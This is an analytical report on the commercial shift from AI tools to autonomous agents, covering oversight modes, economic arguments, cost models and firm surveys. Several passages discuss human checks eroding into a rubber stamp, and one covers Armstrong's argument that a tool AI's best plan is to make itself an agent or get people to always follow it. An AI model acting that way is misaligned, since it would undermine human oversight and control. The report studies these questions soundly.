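# Commercial evidence on the shift from AI tools to autonomous agents

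## What separates a tool from an agent

Businesses use two broad kinds of AI system. A *tool AI* gives an answer, a prediction or a draft, and a person decides what to do with it. An *agent* receives a goal and takes the steps towards it itself, such as running code, editing files and sending messages. Since 2021, AI companies have added more and more agents alongside their tools. Some writers in the 2010s argued that economic pressure would make them do this. How far the shift has gone depends a good deal on what counts as an agent.

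The difference between a tool and an agent is clear in debugging, where AI has helped programmers in three quite different ways.

When GitHub Copilot launched in 2021, Visual Studio Magazine (2021) described it as a code-completion product. If a programmer fixing a bug starts typing a replacement for the faulty line, Copilot suggests a way to complete it. The programmer still does everything else, from finding the fault to running the program again.

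Chat came next, when OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT with a sample conversation in which a user asks how to fix some broken code. The model responds with a request for more context, then a guess that the code never closes a channel (a conduit between parts of the program) and a line meant to close it. The guess was poor because the pasted code already contained an instruction to close that channel, and the new line miscapitalized the channel's name, which is enough to stop the program compiling. The model had only the text of the conversation to work with, so the user had to try the line to discover this.

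The third way dates from 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes a system in which the programmer types out the problem and clicks a button. Codex works in an isolated cloud computer that holds a copy of the codebase. It reads and edits files, runs the tests and, if they fail, tries again. In one of OpenAI's examples, the prompt was an entire bug report for the astronomy library astropy, with an instruction to solve the problem fully. After 1 to 30 minutes, Codex returns a finished change with the test results and a log of its commands. The programmer then reviews the change and asks for revisions or opens a pull request, a formal proposal to merge the change into the shared code.

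### The vocabulary

There is no settled definition of an agent, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges. For its measurements, the paper defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents as software systems that contain one or more AI models and take actions within some environment, and gives fetching information from a website as an example of an action. By that definition, a chatbot that looks up one web page is an agent. For commercial evidence, it works better to define an agent more narrowly, as a system that takes actions over several steps towards a goal that someone has given it.

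The model takes several steps by working in a loop. It writes a request, known as a *tool call*, for outside software to do something, such as search a codebase or run a test. The surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another request or stops.

In "tool call", the word "tool" means the outside software that a model uses, but in "tool AI" it means the AI system itself, which a person uses. Agents make many tool calls, so a rise in tool use is a sign of more agents, not more tool AI.

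Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. AI companies measure usage in tokens and often bill by them. Customers reach a model either through a finished product such as ChatGPT or through an *API*, the interface that lets a firm's own software call the model. The route affects what anyone can learn about how the model is used. For example, Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code, its own coding agent, but it can't reliably tell which API requests belong to the same job.

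*Delegation* means handing an AI system a whole task instead of asking for help with parts of it. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex by OpenAI and university economists, makes much the same distinction between production, in which a user asks the system to do the work, and consultation, in which a user asks for advice or information.

*Autonomy* is how much an agent does and decides before a person steps in. It is easy to confuse with ability, but Feng and colleagues point out that a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a lot if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. They treat autonomy as the designer's choice, whereas Anthropic's researchers see it as emerging in use from the model, the product and the user's habits. The second view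 is more useful for evidence about markets. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, but many users change the settings, so we can't tell from the designer's choice how much autonomy the agent has in use.

### How a person can stay involved

Engineers were grading machine autonomy long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work to the levels of driving automation that car regulation is now based on. Feng and colleagues define five levels for AI agents, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. The levels on one such scale do not correspond to those on another. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, includes a scale by Morris and colleagues on which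 "consultant" describes the AI, not the user, and marks a fairly low level of autonomy. That scale reserves the word "agent" for fully autonomous AI, which would exclude nearly everything that companies now sell as agents.

It is simpler to ask when the person acts.

- **Approving each step.** The agent stops before every action and waits. This is the default in Claude Code. It gives the tightest control, and it becomes less and less practical as the number of steps grows.
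- **Approving the result.** The agent works alone and a person checks what comes out before anyone uses it. OpenAI launched Codex on these terms, with a warning that users must still review all the code it writes. The arrangement suits software because tests catch many mistakes cheaply. In law or medicine the check may take real effort, as Anthropic's researchers note.
- **Watching and interrupting.** The agent keeps going unless someone stops or redirects it. The first cloud version of Codex offered only half of this: users could follow its progress but could not correct its course in the middle of a task. In Claude Code, Anthropic found that people drift towards this arrangement with experience, approving fewer single actions and interrupting more often.
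- **Auditing afterwards.** Someone inspects a record of what the agent did. This scales well, but it comes too late for an action that nobody can undo, such as an email to a customer.

Real products mix these. ChatGPT Work, an office agent that OpenAI introduced in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), lets users redirect it while it runs and approve important actions. A company's administrators can later inspect a record of its conversations and actions. A second AI model also reviews some sensitive actions before they happen, which is a safeguard but not human involvement. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's "user" to be another AI system, so the approver on their scale need not be a person either.

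*Human in the loop* is a loose phrase. It refers to any arrangement in which a person must approve, check or be able to stop what an agent does. It applies equally to a programmer who confirms every edit and a manager who could in principle press a stop button.

### From code completion to office agents

OpenAI has used the name Codex first for a tool and later for agents. In 2021, Codex was the model behind Copilot's suggestions. OpenAI deprecated its Codex models in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, and later reused the name for two agents. Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI as an Agent* (2025) dates Codex CLI, which runs on the programmer's own machine, to 16 April 2025 and the cloud agent to 16 May 2025.

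Agents for office work followed within a year. Anthropic released Claude Cowork in January 2026, at first only to subscribers on plans of $100 or $200 a month. *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (Nolan, 2026) described it as a general-purpose agent that reads, analyses and creates files on a user's computer. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) presented agents that a whole team shares and that handle long-running workflows. ChatGPT Work, released on 9 July, uses Codex technology, operates across a person's apps and files, and can work on one project for hours.

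On 29 September OpenAI went further by launching Dots. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, described them as persistent agents inside ChatGPT that retain context and keep working over time, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) refers to agents with "ongoing responsibilities". A programmer in 2021 handed over the rest of a line of code, whereas a Dots user hands over a continuing duty. These launch dates show what companies were selling, not how customers used it.

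In the newest change, OpenAI plans to merge the Chat and Work tabs of ChatGPT so that people can ask a question and have a task done without switching between them, according to Mangalam (2026) in *OpenAI is merging Chat and Work into one ChatGPT experience*. Codex keeps its own entrance. *OpenAI计划合并ChatGPT聊天与工作模式，Codex仍保持独立* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that from December, ChatGPT and Codex draw on a single token allowance on the Plus, Pro and Business plans, and that ordinary quick chat does not count against it. The usage rules therefore keep a distinction similar to the one between chatting and working that OpenAI is removing from the interface.

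The distinction between tools and agents has never been sharp. The 2025 version of Codex had a "Code" button and an "Ask" button, which only answered questions about a codebase. Johnston and colleagues measured the overlap in the week before 11 June 2026. In Codex, the agent product, 60.3% of turns (a turn is one request and the system's response to it) used at least one outside tool, compared with 21.9% in ChatGPT, the chat product. Because ChatGPT has far more users, it may well have accounted for most of the tool-using turns.

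Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that tool use is only a rough sign of agency. A chatbot that runs a single search and reports back has used a tool but left any action to a person, while some agentic work needs few tools. For brevity, their paper labels all of Codex agentic and all of ChatGPT conversational, so it counts some conversational use as agentic and some agentic use as conversational. Most statistics on the subject rely on a similar shortcut.

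### Four different quantities

Evidence of a shift to agents can concern different quantities, and the four below can move separately. For example, a bank can buy an agent for every employee and find that hardly anyone opens it, while a programmer can let an agent run for forty minutes and then read every line it wrote.

One measure of the shift is the number of firms that have an agent. This number comes from surveys of managers, and payment records offer a partial check by showing which firms pay for AI products. A firm with one agent counts as much as a firm with thousands, and each respondent uses their own definition of "agent".

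The best evidence on how much AI use is agentic comes from AI companies' usage records, but the share depends on the unit of measurement. Among the organisations in Johnston and colleagues' data, 17.3% of users had used Codex in the previous four weeks, yet Codex produced 63.3% of the output tokens. An agent writes a lot of text in the course of a job, and the people who adopt one tend to be heavy users anyway, so counting tokens will nearly always make the shift look larger than counting users.

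Then there is how long agents run unattended, which product logs can time directly. Three kinds of "hours" circulate here, and they are not comparable:

- Anthropic timed single turns in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working to when it stops. The median was about 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, turns had grown to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.
- Johnston and colleagues added up the running time of all of a person's agents over a day. The median OpenAI employee had 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. At the 99th percentile it was about 71 hours in an average day, which is possible only because several agents run at once.
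- The evaluation group METR estimated that the model Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks of nearly five hours. Those are the hours a human would need, and the model's own running time does not enter into it.

Even clock time is an imperfect measure of autonomy because a faster model finishes the same job sooner and so appears less autonomous.

The share of work that no human reviews is the hardest quantity to measure. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls from its API and found that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The other 27% could overstate or understate the share of unreviewed work. When the researchers checked by hand, they found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, which would make the true share higher. But Anthropic cannot see inside its customers' own systems, where an employee may check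 everything before it goes out, which would make the share lower. The sample also counts tool calls rather than jobs, so a coding task with hundreds of file edits has hundreds of times the weight of a task that needs only one. Interviews and case studies show more accurately what people check, but each covers only a few firms.

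## The economic argument that tools become agents

The argument started as a reply to a proposal about safety. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed a non-profit that studied the dangers of advanced AI and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute assumed that a very capable AI would be an agent, and it wanted to work out beforehand how to make the agent's goals safe. Karnofsky objected that nobody had to build an agent.

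Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one for the driver to take or ignore. He divided the process into two steps. Software first calculates which action would best achieve some aim, given its data. A tool then displays the result for a person to consider, whereas an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can write the second one either way, and Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software allowed this. IBM's Watson had played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, but it could just as easily have listed its top answers on a screen.

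Two of the objections Karnofsky answered bear on markets. The first was that teams would choose to build agents anyway, to gain power quickly and outrun their rivals. Karnofsky didn't deny this, but replied that anyone so reckless would be unlikely to apply the institute's safety theory, so the remedy was security against such people. The second was that a tool may need to collect data, which is itself a kind of action. He allowed that a tool could gain autonomy over time, as programmers let it skip particular steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable. A tool might turn into an agent through this kind of sensible engineering.

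### Removing the slow human step

The best-known reply is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen. The "want" is figurative, since the pressure Gwern describes comes from users and competitors. Gwern makes two arguments, one about economics and one about intelligence, which need different evidence.

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much speeding up one part of a process speeds up the whole. If a human step takes a share *s* of the total time, no improvement to the rest can make the process more than 1/*s* times as fast. Gwern's example is a trading program with a human overseer who accounts for half of the delay in each decision. Even an infinitely fast program would only double the speed. The overseer's share of the time also grows as the AI gets faster. Twenty minutes of checking is a small part of a two-hour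 job, but if the AI's work shrinks to one minute, checking takes 95% of the time. At some point a buyer may prefer an agent that is worse in several respects because it is faster or cheaper.

The person may also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a human and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans mostly picked among moves the programs suggested. According to Gwern, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games by around 2007, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

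Gwern also argues that customers want to be at their destination without driving, and that nobody wants directions for their own sake. The essay's commercial example is YouTube, which switched its recommendations from predicting the next video to a method that learns from the longer-term effects of what it recommends. The lead researcher called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years.

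High-speed trading and chess suit the argument well, because in trading a delay of milliseconds costs money, and in chess everyone can see who won. In most office work, a report that arrives an hour later is worth about the same. The human step is still expensive there, but because of the person's wages rather than the delay.

Gwern concludes that buyers will systematically prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", but concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk that many agents fail at once may slow or even stop adoption. Gwern maintains that the pressure to adopt agents will remain even then. This makes the claim hard to refute, because it is consistent with firms either adopting agents or not.

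The argument has since become common. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asserts that AI companies are building agents because it makes business sense, users want them and investors are excited. Its evidence is mostly company announcements, such as OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's January 2025 forecast that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. Such announcements are poor evidence that buyers benefit, though they do show what sellers hope for.

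### Choosing data, computation and experiments

Gwern considers the argument about intelligence the more important of the two. In the essay, an agent is a system trained by *reinforcement learning*, meaning it tries actions and learns from the rewards. Such a system can also act on its own learning.

A program that chooses its own training examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to find the exact temperature at which a material fails, somewhere on a known scale. With tests at random temperatures, it needs on the order of a thousand to locate the point to within a thousandth of the scale. If it can choose the temperatures, it can test the middle of the scale, discard the half that can't contain the answer, and repeat, which takes about ten tests. In general, for an error of ε, the number of examples falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). Gwern cites this as a result for a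 toy problem, and real gains are usually smaller.

The same reasoning applies at other levels. A system can decide how much computation to spend on each input, search for better settings or a better design for itself, and run experiments in the world. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then played against itself, reached positions that had never occurred in human games, and went from professional to superhuman strength.

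Gwern adds what the essay calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act and so be a tool. This holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also considers only ability, not the price of the agent or the damage from a wrong action. Gwern acknowledges that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train.

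The argument about intelligence mainly supports training AI systems as agents, which isn't the same as selling them as agents. A system can act freely while it learns and then only advise its customers. For example, Go players study with programs that learned by self-play, but the programs only suggest moves. The argument also supports selling agents where acting during a job improves the result, as when Codex runs the tests and tries again. Even then, a person can approve the result before anyone uses it. A rise in tool calls would therefore fit the argument about intelligence, while a fall in human checking would be evidence for the economic argument.

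Stuart Armstrong's post *Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a market. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The AI is one of those resources, perhaps the most powerful, so for almost any goal the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. The plan could also do this less explicitly, by arranging for people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice. One commenter objected that a tool told to do some finite thing and stop will stop. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" doesn't limit what the plan contains. It remained unclear how far this toy case applies to real systems.

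Commercial data can't test Armstrong's worry about an AI that conceals what its plan would do, but the argument also works without concealment. A firm that asks an AI system for the cheapest way to process its invoices may well get the answer that the system should process them. Another commenter asked how to keep people from making a tool more like an agent when each small change seems like a good idea at the time. Karnofsky's own policy of dropping review steps one by one is close to that process.

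### Services, forklifts and coexistence

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disputes that advanced AI has to take the form of a general agent. He describes "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each perform bounded tasks, including developing new services. Customers pay for a car that drives or a design that works, and don't care whether a single general mind supplies it. Drexler concludes that self-modifying agents with general intelligence "offer no compelling value".

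Gwern and Drexler disagree less than Gwern's summary suggests. In a reading list, Gwern sums up Drexler's view as the claim that narrow tools will win out economically, but Drexler counts stable, task-focused agents as services, and self-driving cars are one of his report's main examples. A coding agent given one bug report, a copy of the code and half an hour easily fits his model. Sales of such agents therefore support Gwern's argument without refuting Drexler's. A market for agents with broad, open-ended duties would be harder to reconcile with Drexler's model, and OpenAI's Dots are a step in that direction.

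Drexler also offers a different account of why human involvement might fall. Self-driving cars pool their experience, so a fleet of *N* cars gathers a given amount in 1/*N* of the time. If every unfamiliar situation required human advice, supervising a single car would be intolerable. In a large fleet, each correction reaches every car, so each car needs little advice of its own. Human labour per task then shrinks even if nobody decides to remove oversight.

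Drexler argues that competition pushes people to hand over fast tactical decisions, such as trades and missile guidance, but that they can keep strategic ones. Strategy allows time to think, and a system that can make excellent decisions can suggest excellent options instead. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion with a formal model. When people are unsure of their goals and have a powerful tool, the tool tends to end up setting the goals. Taking that role back is difficult because the tool's model of the goal and the method is too large for a person to learn. The paper cites the decline of spatial memory with GPS use as evidence of how opaque tools affect people's own abilities, but navigating is quite different from choosing a destination.

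In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak objects to the argument about intelligence. He points out that a weak person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion, so it makes sense to treat strength as a property of the whole system. Intelligence could work the same way. Developers of GPT models spent the vast majority of their computation training them to continue a given text, which involves no goals or actions in the world. The result is a general problem-solver that either a person or an AI agent can use. If so, most of the system's intelligence comes from static prediction, and a tool need not be much less intelligent than an agent.

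The forklift argument is weaker now than in 2023 because AI companies rely much more on reinforcement learning. OpenAI, for example, used it to train the model behind the 2025 version of Codex on real coding tasks. The economic argument still holds even if Barak is entirely right. If a person and an agent can drive the same forklift, the choice between them depends on cost. Training models to predict may even have made agents cheaper, since, as Barak notes, a developer can get one by fine-tuning or just prompting an existing model.

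Finally, agents can be profitable without displacing every tool. Feng and colleagues show how one agent could handle the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, at each of their five levels of autonomy. A company could sell all five levels. Many uses are also too small to delegate. If a user can settle a question with a chatbot in three minutes, an agent can save at most $3 of that user's time at $60 an hour. Someone who wants to understand a contract needs the explanation more than a finished memo. Chat and agents can both grow, so continued growth in chat is not evidence against the economic argument.

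### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study from the US research organisation RAND, estimates the stakes for a whole economy by comparing two extreme futures from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI makes human workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI agents do the work themselves, and firms can make more of them by buying computing power.

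The difference shows up in the equation for output. In Agent World it is

Y = K^α · [A · (L + ωN)]^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents, and ω is how many workers one agent is worth. The exponent α, capital's share of output, is 0.35. Tool World has the same equation without the ωN term. AI can raise A in both worlds by speeding up research, but only in Agent World can it do research on its own.

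Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. Tool World grew by an average of 2.0% a year, barely above the 1.8% of an economy without AI. Agent World grew by an average of 5.8%, with a median of 4.6%, and by 2045 its output was on average 3.55 times that of Tool World. A few runs with explosive growth raise that average considerably. Compounding the median growth rates for twenty years makes Agent World only about 1.65 times the size of Tool World. In 2% of runs, Tool World finished slightly ahead because agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

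The model's assumptions strongly favour agents. It treats an agent as a perfect substitute for a worker and sets ω between 1 and 10, so an agent is never worse than the average human. It also assumes that agents are already safe and under control, and that the transition costs nothing. Sytsma acknowledges that Agent World's lead is unsurprising, because human population growth limits Tool World by definition. The study also notes that research has found that current AI complements human labour, which is closer to Tool World.

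The economic model is of limited use to a firm deciding whether to buy an agent. The large gains appear only when agents make up 90% or more of the research workforce. Many of those gains come from new ideas that benefit the whole economy, so no single firm collects them. A firm's decision depends instead on the cost of particular jobs.

### When delegation pays

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a single worker's decision whether to do a task by hand or delegate it to AI. Delegating replaces the cost of doing the task by hand with the costs of running the AI and checking its work, plus the expected cost of redoing the task when the check finds an error. More thorough checking costs more because the worker finds obvious errors first, and subtle ones may require an independent recalculation or an expert.

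That cost formula has no term for errors that the check misses. Adding one, and comparing the agent with a person who uses a tool, gives a simple break-even condition. Delegation pays when

w(h_tool − h_agent) > c + (1 − p)[dR + (1 − d)L]

The left side is the saving in wages, where w is the hourly wage and the two h's are the human hours the job takes with a tool and with an agent. On the right, c is the extra computing cost and p is the agent's success rate. When the agent fails, review catches the failure with probability d, and the firm then pays R for rework. If review misses the failure, the firm loses L.

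As a hypothetical example, suppose a worker earns $60 an hour and a job takes two hours with a tool or twenty minutes with an agent, which adds $8 in computing costs. The agent succeeds 80% of the time, review catches 90% of failures, and redoing the work after a caught failure costs $90. Using the agent saves $100 in wages. If a missed failure costs $500, the expected cost of using the agent is 8 + 0.2 × (81 + 50), or about $34, so delegation pays. If a missed failure costs $20,000, the expected cost rises to about $424, and the firm should stick with the tool.

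The same numbers show how good the agent has to be. The last row of the table assumes the person spends all twenty minutes on review.

| | Missed failure costs $500 | Missed failure costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of delegating | about $34 | about $424 |
| Success rate at which delegation starts to pay | about 30% | about 96% |
| Success rate at which review stops paying for itself | about 95% | about 99.9% |

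An agent that fails most of the time can still be worth using if its mistakes cost little. When mistakes are expensive, a firm may be able to review the agent's work more carefully instead of waiting for a better agent. If that review caught 99% of failures, the expected cost would fall to about $66, and delegation would save money as long as the person spent less than about 54 minutes on the job.

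The condition assumes that a person using the tool never makes mistakes, which biases the comparison against the agent. It also ignores the value of finishing sooner, which was Gwern's main concern. An agent's success rate isn't fixed either, since errors build up over many steps and longer jobs fail more often. Finally, L counts only the firm's loss, so if customers bear most of the damage from a mistake, the firm may delegate work that it would otherwise keep.

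### Five predictions

Nobody can observe economic pressure directly, but the argument has consequences that people can check.

1. **Agentic use gains share.** As success rates rise and computing gets cheaper, more jobs pass the break-even point, so delegation should make up a growing part of AI use. A flat or falling share of users and tasks, during a period in which models clearly improved, would count against this. Growth in tokens alone would be weak support because agents write so much text per job.

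2. **Agents outperform tools on net.** The comparison has to include the time people spend writing instructions, checking and repairing, as well as the computing bill. Gwern needs agents to come out ahead after all of that, at least on the jobs firms choose to delegate. The prediction fails if people with agents do no better than similar people with good tools on the same work. Comparing agents with no AI at all doesn't test it.

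3. **Step-by-step approval falls with experience.** Approving every action is the purest case of Amdahl's slow human step, and Karnofsky expected people to drop review steps that had proved reliable. Anthropic has already found this pattern in Claude Code. It would count against the prediction if experienced users approved as many single actions as beginners, or went back to doing so after a bad error. More interruptions would not, since a person can stop approving steps and still be watching.

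4. **Firms that hold back lose ground.** This is what turns a convenience into pressure. If agents cut costs, firms that use them should be able to charge less or earn more, and the rest should lose customers or margins. Stable market positions for firms that stay with tools would be evidence against it, and so would AI companies capturing most of the savings through higher prices. A simple correlation between agents and profits settles little, because well-run firms may both adopt early and grow faster anyway.

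5. **Human checks shrink even where errors are costly.** This is the boldest prediction, and the break-even condition supports it only for extremely reliable agents. With a $20,000 loss at stake, twenty minutes of review keeps paying until the agent fails less than about once in 900 jobs. Gwern expects checks to erode sooner. In high-speed trading, no profitable firm can afford many people in the loop, even though software can run up losses before anyone works out what is wrong. In the US drone programme, Gwern saw a shortage of pilots and signs that operational pressure was turning human control into a rubber stamp. If firms in medicine, law or finance keep their checks, or deepen them, while delegating more work, the prediction is wrong, and Drexler's view that people hand over the fast decisions and keep the weighty ones looks better. Counting approvals won't be enough to tell, because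 a reviewer who clicks "approve" after two seconds still appears in the records as a human in the loop.

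## What surveys of firms report

Surveys of managers are only loose evidence for or against the prediction that agentic use will gain share, because they count firms rather than the work agents do. In 2026, surveys of large companies and technology chiefs found agents in 37% to 55% of organisations, while the US Census Bureau found that about a quarter of American firms used any AI at all. These results are compatible because the surveys covered different firms and measured different things.

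### McKinsey's survey of managers

The consultancy McKinsey ran its 2026 survey online from 4 May to 8 June and received 1,719 responses from 97 countries. The results appear in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which defines agents as AI systems that "act in the real world" and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Respondents said whether their organisation was experimenting with agents, piloting them or *scaling* them, McKinsey's term for use that has spread beyond trials.

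At organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% of respondents reported scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at about 22%.

The growth at large organisations came mostly from companies that already had agents. The share with no agents fell only from 30% to 27%, while the share still experimenting fell from 25% to 16%. The survey is therefore better evidence of agents spreading within large companies than of new companies adopting them.

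Scaling agents "in one or more functions" is also an easy threshold to meet, since one of the survey's eleven functions is enough. IT has the highest share, with 12% of all respondents scaling agents there, followed by knowledge management at 11% and software engineering at 10%. Manufacturing has the lowest, at 3%.

Asked about the whole enterprise, 47% of respondents said their organisations were scaling chatbots, compared with about two in ten for agents and a similar share for software coding agents. These figures cover only one year, so they can't show whether the gap between chatbots and agents is closing.

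More organisations were scaling AI, but the share of respondents who credited it with any contribution to EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes) was 37%, about the same as in 2025. Eight in ten said AI had made them personally more productive. Either those personal gains are small, or they aren't carrying through to the organisation's earnings.

A small group reported much more. Ninety-two respondents, about 6% of the total, attributed at least 5% of EBIT to AI and called its impact significant. Tinkoff and colleagues call them high performers and compare them with everyone else:

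| Share scaling each kind of AI | High performers | Other respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 77% | 45% |
| Software coding agents | 40% | 20% |
| Other agents | 40% | 15% |

High performers use every type of AI more than other firms do, but their lead is proportionally largest in agents other than coding agents. Nearly three-quarters of high performers have fundamentally redesigned workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of other firms. They are also more than twice as likely to spend over 15% of their technology budget on AI.

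This is weak support for the prediction that firms holding back from agents lose ground. Respondents estimated AI's contribution to profit themselves, and those whose companies use AI widely have more AI use to credit for profits. The high performers also differ from the rest in budget, leadership and management, so agents may contribute little to their higher reported profit from AI. The group has only 92 people, so the 40% figures would have a margin of error of about ten points either way even if the sample were random.

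McKinsey's survey sample isn't random. Of the 1,490 respondents who described their own use of AI at work, 654 were C-level executives and another 424 were other executives or senior managers. People in those jobs know their company's plans but may not know how its staff work day to day. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP, which doesn't correct for the size or industry of the respondents' companies. The year-on-year comparison is more reliable than the figures for either year alone, because the two samples were similar. For the questions about headcount, Tinkoff and colleagues also checked the answers of the 552 people who responded in both years and found the same pattern.

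### The US Census Bureau's survey

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey has a much broader base, with a sample of about 1.2 million businesses with employees. The Bureau divides them into six panels and surveys a different panel every two weeks, reaching each business every twelve weeks. From 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026 it added a supplement about AI. About 117,000 businesses responded, a response rate of around 10%.

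*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed survey answers and found that 18% of firms used AI in some business function. The share was 32% when firms were weighted by employment, so that a firm with 1,000 staff counted a hundred times as much as a firm with ten.

Most of the use was narrow. Among firms using AI, 57% had it in three functions or fewer, most often in sales and marketing. Writing or editing was by far the most common task for generative AI. Among users, 66% reported only *augmentation*, meaning that AI helped people do their tasks but didn't take any over. Where AI replaced tasks, 71% of firms said it replaced only a small number. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment.

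With so many responses, chance error in the 18% is a fraction of a percentage point. Nonresponse is a bigger worry, because nine in ten businesses didn't reply, and weights can correct for a firm's size or industry but not for its interest in AI. If 25% of those that didn't reply used AI, for example, the true rate would be about 24%.

The survey doesn't measure agents. Until October 2026, its main question gave "virtual agents" as one example of AI, a term that usually means customer-service chatbots. The *Proposed Supplement Questions* for the Bureau's first AI supplement had a category for "virtual agents or chat bots" but none for systems that carry out multi-step tasks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) lists the second supplement's topics as 15 business functions, operational changes such as training, and firms' reasons for not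 using AI. It does not list agents.

The 66% augmentation figure is the nearest substitute, but a rough one. A programmer who gives Codex an entire bug report and reviews the result could reasonably call that augmentation. A simple chatbot that answers questions a receptionist used to answer has hardly any autonomy, but it still replaces tasks. The figure therefore suggests that few firms had handed over much work by early 2026, but it doesn't put an upper limit on the use of agents.

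A separate Census survey of workers gives similar evidence. Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026) summarizes the survey and says that much AI use at work doesn't seem to involve building autonomous agents. This evidence is also indirect, because workers can use agents without building them.

### Two changes of wording

The Bureau's biweekly figures are the best record of the pace of AI adoption in general. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, compiled by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows use rising from 17.3% of firms in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026 and 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November, the latest figure it gives.

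Two changes of wording interrupt the series. Before November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about "any of its business functions", which includes uses such as marketing and bookkeeping. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Allen (2026) reports that the old measure grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025. That implies a rate of about 9.6% in September. The switch to the broader question therefore added nearly eight points within weeks, slightly more than actual growth added over the following eleven months. Plotting the two questions as a single line would show a boom in late 2025 that didn't happen.

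The second change came on 19 October 2026, when the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", explaining that this was formerly called AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) traces the new term to an executive order. The measured rate hardly moved, going from 24.6% to 24.2% and then 25.0%, but *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports a rise in "do not know" answers. The new list of examples includes "virtual SI agents for customer service", so the revised question still can't separate agents from chatbots.

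Large firms lead here, as they do in McKinsey's survey. In Willison's averages of six successive surveys, use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from around 30% early in 2026 to 40.7% by October. Firms with one to four employees reached 23.3%.

### KPMG's and Gartner's figures for agents

The accounting and consulting firm KPMG surveys leaders of large American companies about agents every quarter. *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026), the latest edition on KPMG's site, reports that 53% of organisations had deployed agents. KPMG surveyed 204 executives and business leaders between 28 April and 25 May 2026, all at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion.

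The earlier readings make it hard to know what to do with this number:

| Quarter | Organisations that had deployed agents |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 11% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 33% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 42% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 26% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 55% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 53% |

The figure for the second quarter of 2025 comes from HRO Today, a trade publication, and the next from KPMG's *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025). If the samples all had about 200 people, chance would rarely produce a fall from 42% to 26%. It's also unlikely that so many large companies abandoned their agents in the autumn and brought them back by spring, while other companies adopted agents too. More probably, the mix of respondents changed, or respondents interpreted "deployed" differently. KPMG's *AI Quarterly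 Pulse Survey* (2026) presents the 26% as "more than double" the figure for the first quarter of 2025, but it was also sixteen points lower than the previous quarter's figure.

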